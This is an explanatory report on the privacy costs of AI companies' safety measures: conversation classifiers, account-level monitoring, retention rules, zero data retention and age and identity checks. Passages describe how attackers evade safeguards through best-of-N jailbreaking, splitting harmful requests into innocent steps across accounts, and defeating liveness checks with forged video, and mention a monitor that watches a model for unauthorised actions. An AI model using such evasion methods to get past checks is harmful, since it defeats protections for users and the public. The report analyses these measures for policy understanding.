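# The surveillance costs of safety measures in deployed AI systems

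## What is a surveillance cost, and why do AI safety measures have one?

A surveillance cost is what people lose when someone watches them, or gathers and keeps information about them, to make a service safer. AI chatbot companies impose such costs in several ways. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, scan conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI also estimates from an account's activity whether its user is under 18, and both companies send some users to an outside firm that photographs their face or passport. Each check leaves information about the user on the computers of the AI company or the outside firm. Since the scans cover everybody, most of that information concerns people who have done nothing wrong.

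### Why the company can see the conversation

An AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers fixed in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most people have neither, so they type into a website or an app, which sends the text to the company's data centre, where the model runs, and then displays the answer. Encryption protects the text on the way, but ordinarily the company's computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. A chatbot's operator therefore receives the user's messages in readable form, unlike the operator of an encrypted messaging app, which only relays messages it cannot read from one person to another.

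*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways of releasing a model on a scale. Towards one end are hosted models, which users reach through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. Further along are open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download and run on their own machine without sending the developer any text. The developer may ask for contact details and agreement to some rules before the download, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this shows who took a copy and doesn't constrain how they use it. Including a monitoring program with the model hardly helps, because anyone with access to the model can trivially disable such tools, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

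Local use therefore protects privacy and hides abuse by the same mechanism. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benefits of open weights, because sensitive data can stay on the premises, and among the risks, because developers cannot detect misuse or trace it to a source. But the largest open models need far more computing power than a home machine has, so people often use them through another company's servers, and that company can see the text.

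### What the measures are for

Much of the danger comes from people who want help harming others. Bengio and colleagues document AI use in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, and report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use it in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, a news article on an October 2025 OpenAI report, gives some idea of what a company finds when it looks for misuse. By then, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including an organised crime group, apparently in Cambodia, and a Russian influence operation.

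OpenAI also watches for signs of suicide and self-harm, which became a priority after the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. It watches for threats of violence too, and may send them to a human reviewer and then to the police. For minors, it limits sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things.

Some defences need no information about the user. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data, without recording who asked for what. But Bengio and colleagues found that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Each step may look innocent, and only someone who keeps the steps and reads them together can recognise the harmful request. BGR reports that OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour more than for single exchanges.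 OpenAI also concedes that translating a text, modifying code or creating a website may be harmless or abusive depending on the context, and judging the context takes more information about the person asking. Safety at a hosted service tends to reduce users' privacy mainly because a single request is often ambiguous, which pushes the company to store data for longer and learn more about its users. Protecting minors raises a simpler version of the same problem, since a company cannot treat a 15-year-old differently without estimating users' ages.

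The measures fall into three families:

- Reading content. Classifiers, which are programs that score a message, conversation or account for the likelihood that it belongs to some category such as threats of violence, go through what users type, and human reviewers look at some of what the classifiers flag. This is misuse monitoring.
- Inferring traits from behaviour. The main example is age prediction, in which a company works out a user's probable age group from how and when that person uses the account.
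- Demanding proof. The company asks for an official document, a live picture of the face, or both, to establish who the user is (identity verification) or whether the user is old enough.

A user can go for years without noticing the reading or the inferring, but will notice a demand for proof. One family can also lead to another. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes ChatGPT's face check as an appeals process for people whose age is predicted wrongly, so a doubtful inference from behaviour leads to a request for much more sensitive information.

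### Four parts of the cost

The vocabulary for privacy harms comes largely from American privacy law. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) defends a view he has developed since the early 2000s, that privacy is a family of sixteen related problems with no single essence. Surveillance is one of them. His two main objections to it are that it discourages lawful speech, reading and exploration of ideas, and that it gives the watchers too much power. He also grants that surveillance has benefits, which sometimes outweigh the problems. This report uses "cost" in the same sense, to mean a harm that the benefits may or may not outweigh. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) calls Solove's taxonomy, and a later typology of harms by Danielle Citron and Solove, foundational and widely used, but objects that both derive from US case law and that people experience privacy harms rather differently.

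For safety measures at AI companies, the surveillance cost has four parts:

1. The intrusion itself. A company reads, scores, infers or questions, and this counts even if nothing further comes of it.
2. Exposure through theft or error. Information reaches people who should never have had it, because thieves take it or because someone handles it carelessly. Solove calls this problem insecurity.
3. Use for a new purpose. Someone takes information that a user gave for one reason and uses it for another, without the user's consent. A chat log that turns into evidence in court belongs here, however lawful the court's order.
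4. Changed behaviour. People who know or suspect that someone is watching stop asking lawful questions, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

Scholars disagree about whether the intrusion should count by itself. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Calo (2011) sorts the vast majority of privacy harms into two kinds: the unwanted perception of being observed, and the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns. Under this scheme, a user who never learns that a classifier scored a conversation suffers no harm of the first kind, and none of the second until somebody acts on the score. Solove's worry about the watchers' power does not depend on what the user knows. His broader reading suits this subject better, because a company that keeps millions of conversations can search them even if nobody is thinking about it.

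American courts have tended to take the narrower view. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly labelled people as terrorists in their files, and the Supreme Court rejected the claims of those whose files had not yet been sent to anyone else. Solove replies that a reasonable person would be distressed by such a label whether or not the file was shared. A wrong flag on a chatbot account raises the same question when no one outside the company ever sees it.

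The four parts also differ in how likely and how serious they are. Intrusion is close to certain and usually slight. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) argues that slight harms such as anxiety and frustration become serious when they fall on millions of people, and that courts miss this because they look at one plaintiff at a time. Exposure is a risk of something worse, such as identity theft. That risk and the chance of a new use both last as long as the record does. Changed behaviour depends on what users believe, so even if a company deleted every conversation within an hour, users who didn't believe it would change their behaviour just as much.

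### Who holds the records

Five parties matter: the user, the AI company, the verification vendor, any subcontractors the vendor uses, and the state. The verification vendor checks documents and faces for other businesses; OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Persona. A vendor's subcontractors might include a firm that rents it storage. The state's police, courts and regulators can demand records from any of the other four.

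Data protection law divides the private parties into controllers, which decide why and how data are used, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for users, calls Anthropic the controller of the verification data, meaning that Anthropic sets the rules for how the data may be used and how long they are kept. Persona processes the data "on our behalf, under our instructions". OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) likewise describes vendors that act on OpenAI's instructions. These roles determine who is responsible for what, but they don't tell a user where the data are. The risk of theft depends on that location, and in Anthropic's case Persona holds the passport data.

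### One user's day

Ines, an invented user, is 34 and looks after computer networks for small firms. The rules below are the ones the companies publish.

In the morning, ransomware hits one of Ines's clients, and she asks Claude how that strain spreads between machines. A classifier scores the conversation as a probable breach of the rules on cyberattacks and flags it. Because it was flagged, Anthropic keeps the question and answer for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* Otherwise, Ines could have deleted the conversation and Anthropic would have cleared it from its storage within 30 days.

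At lunch Ines opens ChatGPT, which she mostly uses in the late afternoon to help her son with his homework. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals the system may consider, including general conversation topics, the times of day the account is used and how long it has existed. From these signals, the system predicts that her account may belong to someone under 18, although she gave her real date of birth when she signed up. Her account switches to the version for teenagers, and she gets an email inviting her to verify her age. She could keep the restrictions, but she chooses to verify, and Persona takes a live picture of her face. In some countries it would also ask for an official document. Persona deletes the picture within seven days of the check and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate.

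In the evening she tries a Claude feature that requires her to verify her identity with Anthropic. This time Persona needs her passport and may ask for another live picture. Persona stores the images on its systems. Anthropic can view them there, for example to review an appeal, but promises not to copy them.

| Record | Holder | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged question and answer | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
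| Classifier scores | Anthropic | Up to 7 years |
| Account history behind the age prediction | OpenAI | Varies with the type of data and the user's settings |
| Predicted age group | OpenAI | No fixed period in its help page |
| Picture of the face, for the age check | Persona, for OpenAI | Up to 7 days after the check |
| Date of birth or age estimate | OpenAI | No fixed period in its help page |
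| Passport image and any picture of the face, for the identity check | Persona, for Anthropic | Anthropic decides; no period in its help page |

A third company has handled pictures of Ines twice in one day, under two sets of instructions, though she would probably say that she had dealt with only two companies. The evening's check also linked a verified legal name to the account that holds the morning's flagged question about ransomware. Solove calls this linking of information to a particular person "identification". It adds nothing to the conversation itself, but it makes a theft more damaging and a police request easier to fulfil.

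### Safety data and other data

Companies keep conversations for other reasons besides safety. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists purposes that include answering the user, developing new features, training models, personalising the service, personalising advertisements on its Free and Go plans, monitoring content for misuse and estimating age. One stored conversation can serve several of these. If Ines asks ChatGPT about headaches, OpenAI uses the text to answer her and checks it for misuse. It may also use the text to train a later model, unless she has opted out, and the general topic to help predict her age. OpenAI's European policy is more informative because it gives the types of data and the legal basis for each purpose, and it does not list personalised advertising.

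The privacy settings that users know best control how companies use data for their products. BGR notes that opting out of training does not stop the monitoring. OpenAI deletes "temporary" chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic needs the user's permission to keep de-identified data for training for up to five years, but it retains flagged conversations without asking.

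Flagging a conversation can also change what it is used for. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy under which the company uses flagged conversations for "model improvement" even when the user has opted out of training. The stated aims are better detection of harmful content, policy enforcement and AI safety research. Anthropic could fairly answer that this is still safety work and that the policy discloses it, but Ines, who asked a question for her job and had opted out of training, might just as fairly say that her conversation is being used for a new purpose.

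Anthropic sets narrower limits on data from identity and age checks. It says it will use them only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and never for training. OpenAI does not receive the images from its age checks, but it does receive a date of birth, which falls under its general privacy policy. The US version of that policy gives a single list of purposes, including advertising, for a long list of data types, including information given to establish age or identity. Users therefore cannot tell from the policy whether OpenAI uses verified birth dates to choose advertisements.

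## How does misuse monitoring work, and what records does it leave?

Misuse monitoring begins while the model is still answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, instructed or further trained to recognise breaches of the company's rules. Several run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a similar check on prompts, answers and uploaded files, using an internal version of the moderation tool the company offers developers.

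Both companies also use hash matching. At Anthropic, software computes a short code from each uploaded image and compares it with the codes of known images of child sexual abuse. This finds only images that have already been catalogued. The companies depend on classifiers for everything else, and classifiers make mistakes.

After a high score, the company can intervene immediately. If a user seems to want spam or malware, Anthropic may add instructions to the system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user's message. In a few cases it stops the answer. OpenAI usually warns the user or blocks the answer, and it may prevent the user from sharing the chat.

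A check like this needs the text only while the classifier scores it, but companies usually keep both the text and the score longer. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use, which may contain the prompt, the answer and the classifier's output, for up to 30 days. The ChatGPT and Claude apps keep the text regardless of monitoring, so that people can find their old chats.

### From one message to a whole account

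A single score reveals little about a person, so the companies also look at scores together. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its system, mentions metrics on users who break the rules, with thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's tests and safeguards, describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations. OpenAI also trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, which means an old flag can change the answers someone gets later.

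Classifiers that need little compute make the first pass, and stronger ones follow. In a safeguards plan for its more capable models, Anthropic combines real-time classifiers, which block answers, with more powerful "offline" ones, which search for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The offline classifiers run after the model has answered, so the company must have stored the text.

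Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give an unusually detailed account of a check on whole accounts. They work at Anthropic and wanted to watch "computer use", a feature with which Claude operates a computer by clicking and typing. Suppose a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and no single click shows which. Their method has four steps:

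1. A language model condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a summary of a few hundred. The summary covers the user's apparent intent, any effects in the real world and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user has been doing.
3. The model assigns a level of harm and cites conversations that support its view.
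4. A human reviewer reads the report. If it suggests misuse, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts as well.

Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide about harm. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not mentioned such attempts. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst conduct the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

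With this method, people read fewer raw conversations, but Anthropic now also holds a written summary of an individual customer's activities. The company restricts access to the summaries as it does to the conversations, but Sumers and colleagues don't say how long it keeps the summaries.

OpenAI has added a monitor that inspects GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour whenever the model uses tools for a customer, according to the system card. Because the reasoning and actions contain the customer's files and requests, the monitor also reads the customer's work.

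### Who reads the flagged conversations

When OpenAI's software flags a conversation or account, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. So a flag on one message can lead a reviewer to read others that the software didn't flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewer then dismisses the case, acts on it or passes it on for closer review. A few cases are investigated further, which can lead to a report to the police.

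The reviewers are not all employees. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers see users' content for four reasons:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to give support or fix a fault;
- to handle legal matters;
- to improve its models.

Opting out of training removes only the last of these. OpenAI logs every access and trains the people with access in security and privacy. It stores content in the United States and "around the world", but its description of human access omits the number of reviewers and the countries they work in.

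Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* is more open about how routine human review is. Reviewers, including trained workers at service providers, read some chats to improve the product and others to enforce the rules. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to a provider, but a CV pasted into the chat still identifies the user. Google and OpenAI both advise users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

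Anthropic's strictest published rules protect certain business customers. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that, by default, no employee can read these customers' conversations with Anthropic's most capable models. If software flags a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter.

Outsiders don't know how much human reviewers read. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their pipelines don't give the share of conversations that classifiers flag, the share that reaches a human, or the share of flags that the human rejects. Google refers only to "a subset of chats". Sumers and colleagues measured how often their system's harm ratings agreed with those of human reviewers, but they didn't report the figures. Without such numbers, an outsider can't tell whether a flagged user is more likely to be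 a criminal or someone like Ines, the network engineer who asked about ransomware for her job.

### Warnings, limits and bans

If the reviewer, or in simple cases the software, finds a breach, the company can warn the user, limit the account or close it. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* lists a breach's severity and any earlier breaches among the factors in this choice, so OpenAI must keep some record of past breaches. OpenAI says it "may" notify the user and give reasons, and the user can appeal.

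OpenAI may temporarily limit developers' access to models with strong hacking abilities while it is still reviewing suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

OpenAI says in its statement on community safety that when it bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To recognise a returning user, it must keep some information about the old account to compare with the new one.

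### How long the records last

The table compares the free and paid versions for individuals. It draws on Anthropic's retention page, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's description of human access and Google's notice of October 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini Apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
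| Flagged chats | No fixed period; security or legal needs can extend storage | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years after human review; possibly longer to prevent abuse |
| Classifier scores | No period given | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | No period given |
| Human access | Authorised staff and contractors, for four reasons | Human reviewers help enforce the rules | Staff and contractors, to improve the product and enforce the rules |
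| Deleting a chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Anthropic erases it within 30 days, with exceptions for flagged chats and legal needs | Does not remove chats that a human has reviewed |
| Temporary or incognito chat | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | Anthropic does not train on it; the rules for flagged chats still apply | Google keeps it for 72 hours |
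| Opting out of training | Monitoring and storage continue | Monitoring and storage continue | Monitoring continues; Google keeps new chats for 72 hours |

Anthropic is the only one of the three to say how long it keeps classifier scores, and the period is long, at seven years compared with two for the text. Both periods start from an automated flag, and its retention page lists no shorter period for flags that a reviewer later decides were mistakes. The page also doesn't explain why scores are kept longer than the text. The likely reason is repeat offences, since a company that punishes a second breach more severely needs a record of the first. But Anthropic may still hold a score that marks a conversation as a probable breach for up to five years after deleting the conversation, when nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

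Google's three-year retention applies only to chats that a person has reviewed. Users can't delete the reviewed copy, and Google keeps related data with it, such as language, device type and location information. A temporary chat read by a safety reviewer seems to fall under both the 72-hour rule and the three-year rule.

OpenAI's exceptions are harder to assess because retention for "security or legal obligations" has no time limit. A court has already imposed such a legal obligation by ordering OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, in the case that prompted OpenAI's public response to The New York Times.

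### Why opting out of training does not stop monitoring

The privacy setting controls whether chats are used for training, but not whether they are monitored. If a Gemini user turns off "Keep activity", Google stores future chats for a shorter time and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Google still uses those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

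If any user could opt out of monitoring, scammers and spies would be the first to do so, and the company would be left inspecting people who had nothing to hide. That justifies checking everyone's messages, but it doesn't settle how long to keep them, or whether to train safety models on the flagged ones without asking, as a version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed.

### Why patterns need storage

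A classifier needs only a prompt and its answer to decide whether to block that answer, and the company can delete both as soon as it has the score. But the company can't notice that today's request completes something that began three weeks ago unless it still has the earlier request, or at least a record derived from it.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 therefore gives little protection against a patient attacker, unless somebody notices the first few dozen failures and closes the account.

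A running count of blocked prompts would catch that attack without storing any text, but it would miss the click farm, where each request is acceptable by itself and so gets a low score. Sumers and colleagues argue that systems that reduce each exchange to a number lose the information that reveals the pattern. They also want to find harms that nobody has thought of yet, and no one can decide in advance what to count for those.

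Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. *Clio* (2024), on an Anthropic tool for studying conversations in bulk, reports coordinated misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In some of the cases behind Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, criminals had stolen a business customer's login details. The business would presumably want to know about the theft, but it shows up only as a departure from the account's normal activity, so detecting it requires a record of that activity.

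These arguments support keeping text for some time, but they don't establish how long. Anthropic chose 30 days for its most capable models and has not explained why a week would be too short. Even 30 days is too short to keep a full record of a spy who spreads the work over three months, unless an early step is flagged.

### Zero data retention and the strongest models

OpenAI has offered approved business customers zero data retention, which leaves their prompts and answers out of its abuse logs. In return, these customers take responsibility for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps content out of those logs but lets other features store it.

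Zero data retention has exceptions. Some functions require storage, so files that a customer uploads through the API remain until the customer deletes them or they expire. To reduce computation, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results of a prompt for up to 24 hours. If a classifier suspects that an uploaded image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to report such material.

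In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the arrangement for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. From 9 June, business customers who wanted either model had to accept 30 days' storage of prompts and answers, even if they used it through another company's cloud. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service blocked requests to Fable 5 from customers who had not switched on a setting called "provider data share", although Anthropic says that the stored data stay with Amazon. The 30-day rule now also covers the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both models, the latest of which Anthropic added to the list in its *Covered Models* on 9 November.

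Anthropic says the stakes are higher with these models because they are more useful to an attacker, and that campaigns such as state espionage or data extortion become visible only across many requests. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, struggled with the 30-day retention rule. A law firm, for example, holds privileged papers that only certain people may see, and storing them on a supplier's computers for 30 days can breach the firm's duties even if no one there reads them.

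In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares this policy with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. OpenAI did not dispute that monitoring has to look across requests. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, does so automatically while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but its staff don't see the text.

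However, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It can do this in two ways. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may read that content.

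Anthropic changed course in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity and sends any flags to the customer to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer is then responsible for staffing the alert queue. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this permission, and its real-time classifiers still check every request.

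In both companies' schemes, software that the AI company wrote still reads everything. The customer gains control over the stored copy and a promise that the AI company's employees won't see it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, since a company can discard the prompts and still keep metadata and safety signals.

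### The case for keeping conversations, and the objection

The companies argue, with good reason, that some misuse can't be seen in a single exchange. Stored context can also help innocent users. A reviewer who sees only Ines's question about ransomware may suspect her, but one who also sees months of routine network maintenance probably won't. OpenAI defends letting its reviewers read beyond a single exchange on these grounds, since automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it.

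Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over several months, including fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks. Its announcement does not include the number of these cases that the 30-day log revealed and the real-time checks would have missed, so it is hard to judge how much the storage helps.

The privacy objection is that stored text can be stolen or put to new uses, such as disclosure under a court order. Access controls limit what employees can do with the text, but they don't remove either risk. Large businesses raised a version of this objection, and Anthropic responded by designing its new system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

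Individual users have no comparable bargaining power, and neither company has offered them customer-held storage. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June, it told people on its Free, Pro and Max plans that nothing would change for them, because it was already keeping their conversations.

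## How do identity and age checks work, and what do they collect?

Misuse monitoring shows a company what someone does with an account, but not who they are or how old they are. Anyone with an email address can usually open an account, and a banned user can open another. To learn more, the company has to ask for evidence, such as a passport or a live picture of the user's face, or guess from the user's behaviour. Anthropic mostly checks who a user is, while OpenAI, at least for ordinary ChatGPT users, mostly checks whether the user is an adult, starting with a guess based on behaviour.

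### The steps of an identity check

Anthropic's check combines a government photo ID with a selfie, biometric matching and liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its help pages how Persona's software works, but checks of this kind usually follow the same steps. Suppose Ines, the invented network engineer, has to verify her identity with her passport.

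1. She photographs the page with her picture on it. The software looks for blur, glare and missing corners, and may ask her to try again.
2. The software works out which country issued the passport and tests whether it is genuine. It compares the layout, typefaces and visible security features with a known example, and looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen or a photocopy.
3. It reads her name, date of birth, document number and expiry date.
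4. She takes a live picture or a short video of her face.
5. A liveness check tests whether the camera sees a living person and not a photograph, mask or recording. It may ask her to turn her head, or look for reflections that give away a screen.
6. A neural network turns the passport portrait and the selfie into face templates, one list of numbers for each.
7. The software computes how similar the two templates are and compares the result with a threshold.
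8. The vendor reports the outcome to the AI company.

Reading a passport's data includes verifying its check digits. If Ines was born on 15 March 1992, her passport encodes the date as 920315. Multiplying the digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adding the products gives 63 + 6 + 0 + 21 + 3 + 5 = 98, and the last digit of the sum, 8, is printed after the date. If a forger changes 92 to 82, the sum becomes 91, so the check digit would have to be 1. The check catches misreadings and careless forgeries, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the right digit.

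Users who can install any software they like can defeat liveness checks by bypassing the camera and sending in forged video, according to *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute. This is a bigger problem on desktop computers than on phones, whose makers control more of the software. That may be why Anthropic now asks for a phone with a camera, when an earlier version of its help page also accepted a computer with a webcam. Anthropic gives no reason for the change.

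The comparison of faces never returns a plain "same" or "different". If the two templates are the lists **a** and **b**, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The closer s is to 1, the more alike the faces. The system accepts the user if s is at least t, a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering t lets in more impostors who resemble the person in the passport, while raising it rejects more genuine owners whose passport photo is old or whose selfie is dark. Better software reduces both kinds of error.

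The AI company may need only a yes or a no, but the vendor handles a picture of the document, everything printed on it, at least one picture of the face and two face templates.

### Matching, searching and estimating

People often use "facial recognition" for three different tasks. *FATE*, a presentation by Hanaoka (2025) on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates them by the question each is used to answer.

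| Task | Question | What the software needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one matching | Is this the same person? | Two pictures, such as a selfie and a passport portrait | A similarity score |
| One-to-many search | Who is this? | One picture and a collection of known faces | A list of possible matches |
| Facial age estimation | How old is this person? | One picture | A number of years |

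Searching for a face among many others is much riskier for innocent people than checking it against one document. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. It needs only one comparison to check Ines's face against her own passport, but searching for her among 10 million other people takes 10 million comparisons and would produce about ten wrong matches, each pointing to an innocent person.

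The ID checks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are one-to-one matches, and their help pages don't mention searching for a face among many others. But a stored face template makes such a search possible later, because software can compare it with any other template of the same kind. Persona's exposed code has also raised questions about what the company screens people against.

Age estimation does not identify anyone. Face recognition systems compare two photos and use differently built networks, trained for a different objective, as NIST notes in its instructions to developers. An age estimator processes one photo, which can then be deleted. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) write in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the report on NIST's tests, that the method needs no lasting storage of a photo or of biometric data derived from it. Whether the photo is actually deleted depends on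 the vendor's policy, and the user has no way to check.

### What Anthropic collects

For identity checks on Claude, Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. The document must be the physical original, with a photo, undamaged and in date. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots, student cards, employee badges and temporary paper IDs. It also refuses digital IDs such as mobile driving licences, some of which could disclose less information than a physical card. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. The person verifying on its behalf needs a photo ID and may have to take a selfie.

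A new privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises the relevant change in two sentences, saying that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. The policy itself goes into more detail, as Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* shows by quoting it. Depending on the method, the data include:

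- an image of the identity document;
- the information on it, such as the ID number and date of birth;
- a photo or video of the face;
- "facial geometry templates", which the policy concedes may count as biometric data in some places;
- the result, for example whether the user is above an age threshold.

OpenAI, by contrast, tells people verifying their age that they may cover the ID number before uploading a picture of the ID. An age check doesn't require the number, but an identity check can use it to recognise a document already used for another account.

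As data controller, Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the images, but it has not told users how long that is. On an earlier version of its page, Anthropic promised that Persona would delete the data in line with "the retention limits we've set". ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted at the time that the page gave no specific period. The current page omits the promise to delete the data.

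### Whom Anthropic asks

The help page lists three occasions for a check: when a user opens certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic's spokespeople have described a narrower use. In April, one told Business Insider that the check applied to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. In June, after the new policy appeared, the company said the policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that verification would let them appeal instead of losing access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gives the same explanation, and both articles rely on reporting by TechCrunch.

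These accounts can all be true, since the spokespeople may have described how Anthropic mostly uses a power that its documents define more broadly. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of the help page, shows changes only to the instructions for appealing a ban, so the three occasions are the same in both versions. A user who opens a restricted feature may therefore still have to show a passport, even if no classifier has flagged the account.

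If the June explanation describes most cases, the people whose passports Persona holds for Anthropic would mostly be people Anthropic suspects of breaking its rules, and some of them would be false positives like Ines. She would be giving up sensitive data that can't show her question about ransomware was innocent. Her passport can help Anthropic see whether it has already banned her, and make it easier to hold her responsible for what she does next.

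She could also refuse. The policy says the data is collected "if you choose to" verify, but Tanya Chib, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that it does not say what happens to people who decline. If someone who is appealing the loss of an account declines, the appeal will probably fail.

The earlier help page also said that Anthropic might ban an account after verification, for reasons that included creation of the account from an unsupported location and use by someone under 18. A passport shows the holder's age directly.

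In the same month, Anthropic had a different reason to identify its users. The US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reports that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities and so had to withdraw the models from everyone. The company says the policy change was unrelated, and the dates support this, since it published the policy on 8 June, before the government acted. But the episode shows how a rule about nationality can make identity checks necessary, because age estimation and conversation logs can't establish nationality as a passport can.

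Anthropic checks age separately. It requires Claude users to be 18 or over, and it announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being younger and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo. SQ Magazine reports that those users can prove their age through another vendor, Yoti, by submitting either a selfie, which software uses to estimate their age, or a scan of a document.

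### Identity as a key to stronger tools

OpenAI also checks identities, mainly those of people who want its more powerful tools. In April 2025 it began asking some organisations for a representative's government ID before they could use certain advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals can verify their identity to face fewer obstacles when asking for help with hacking-related work.

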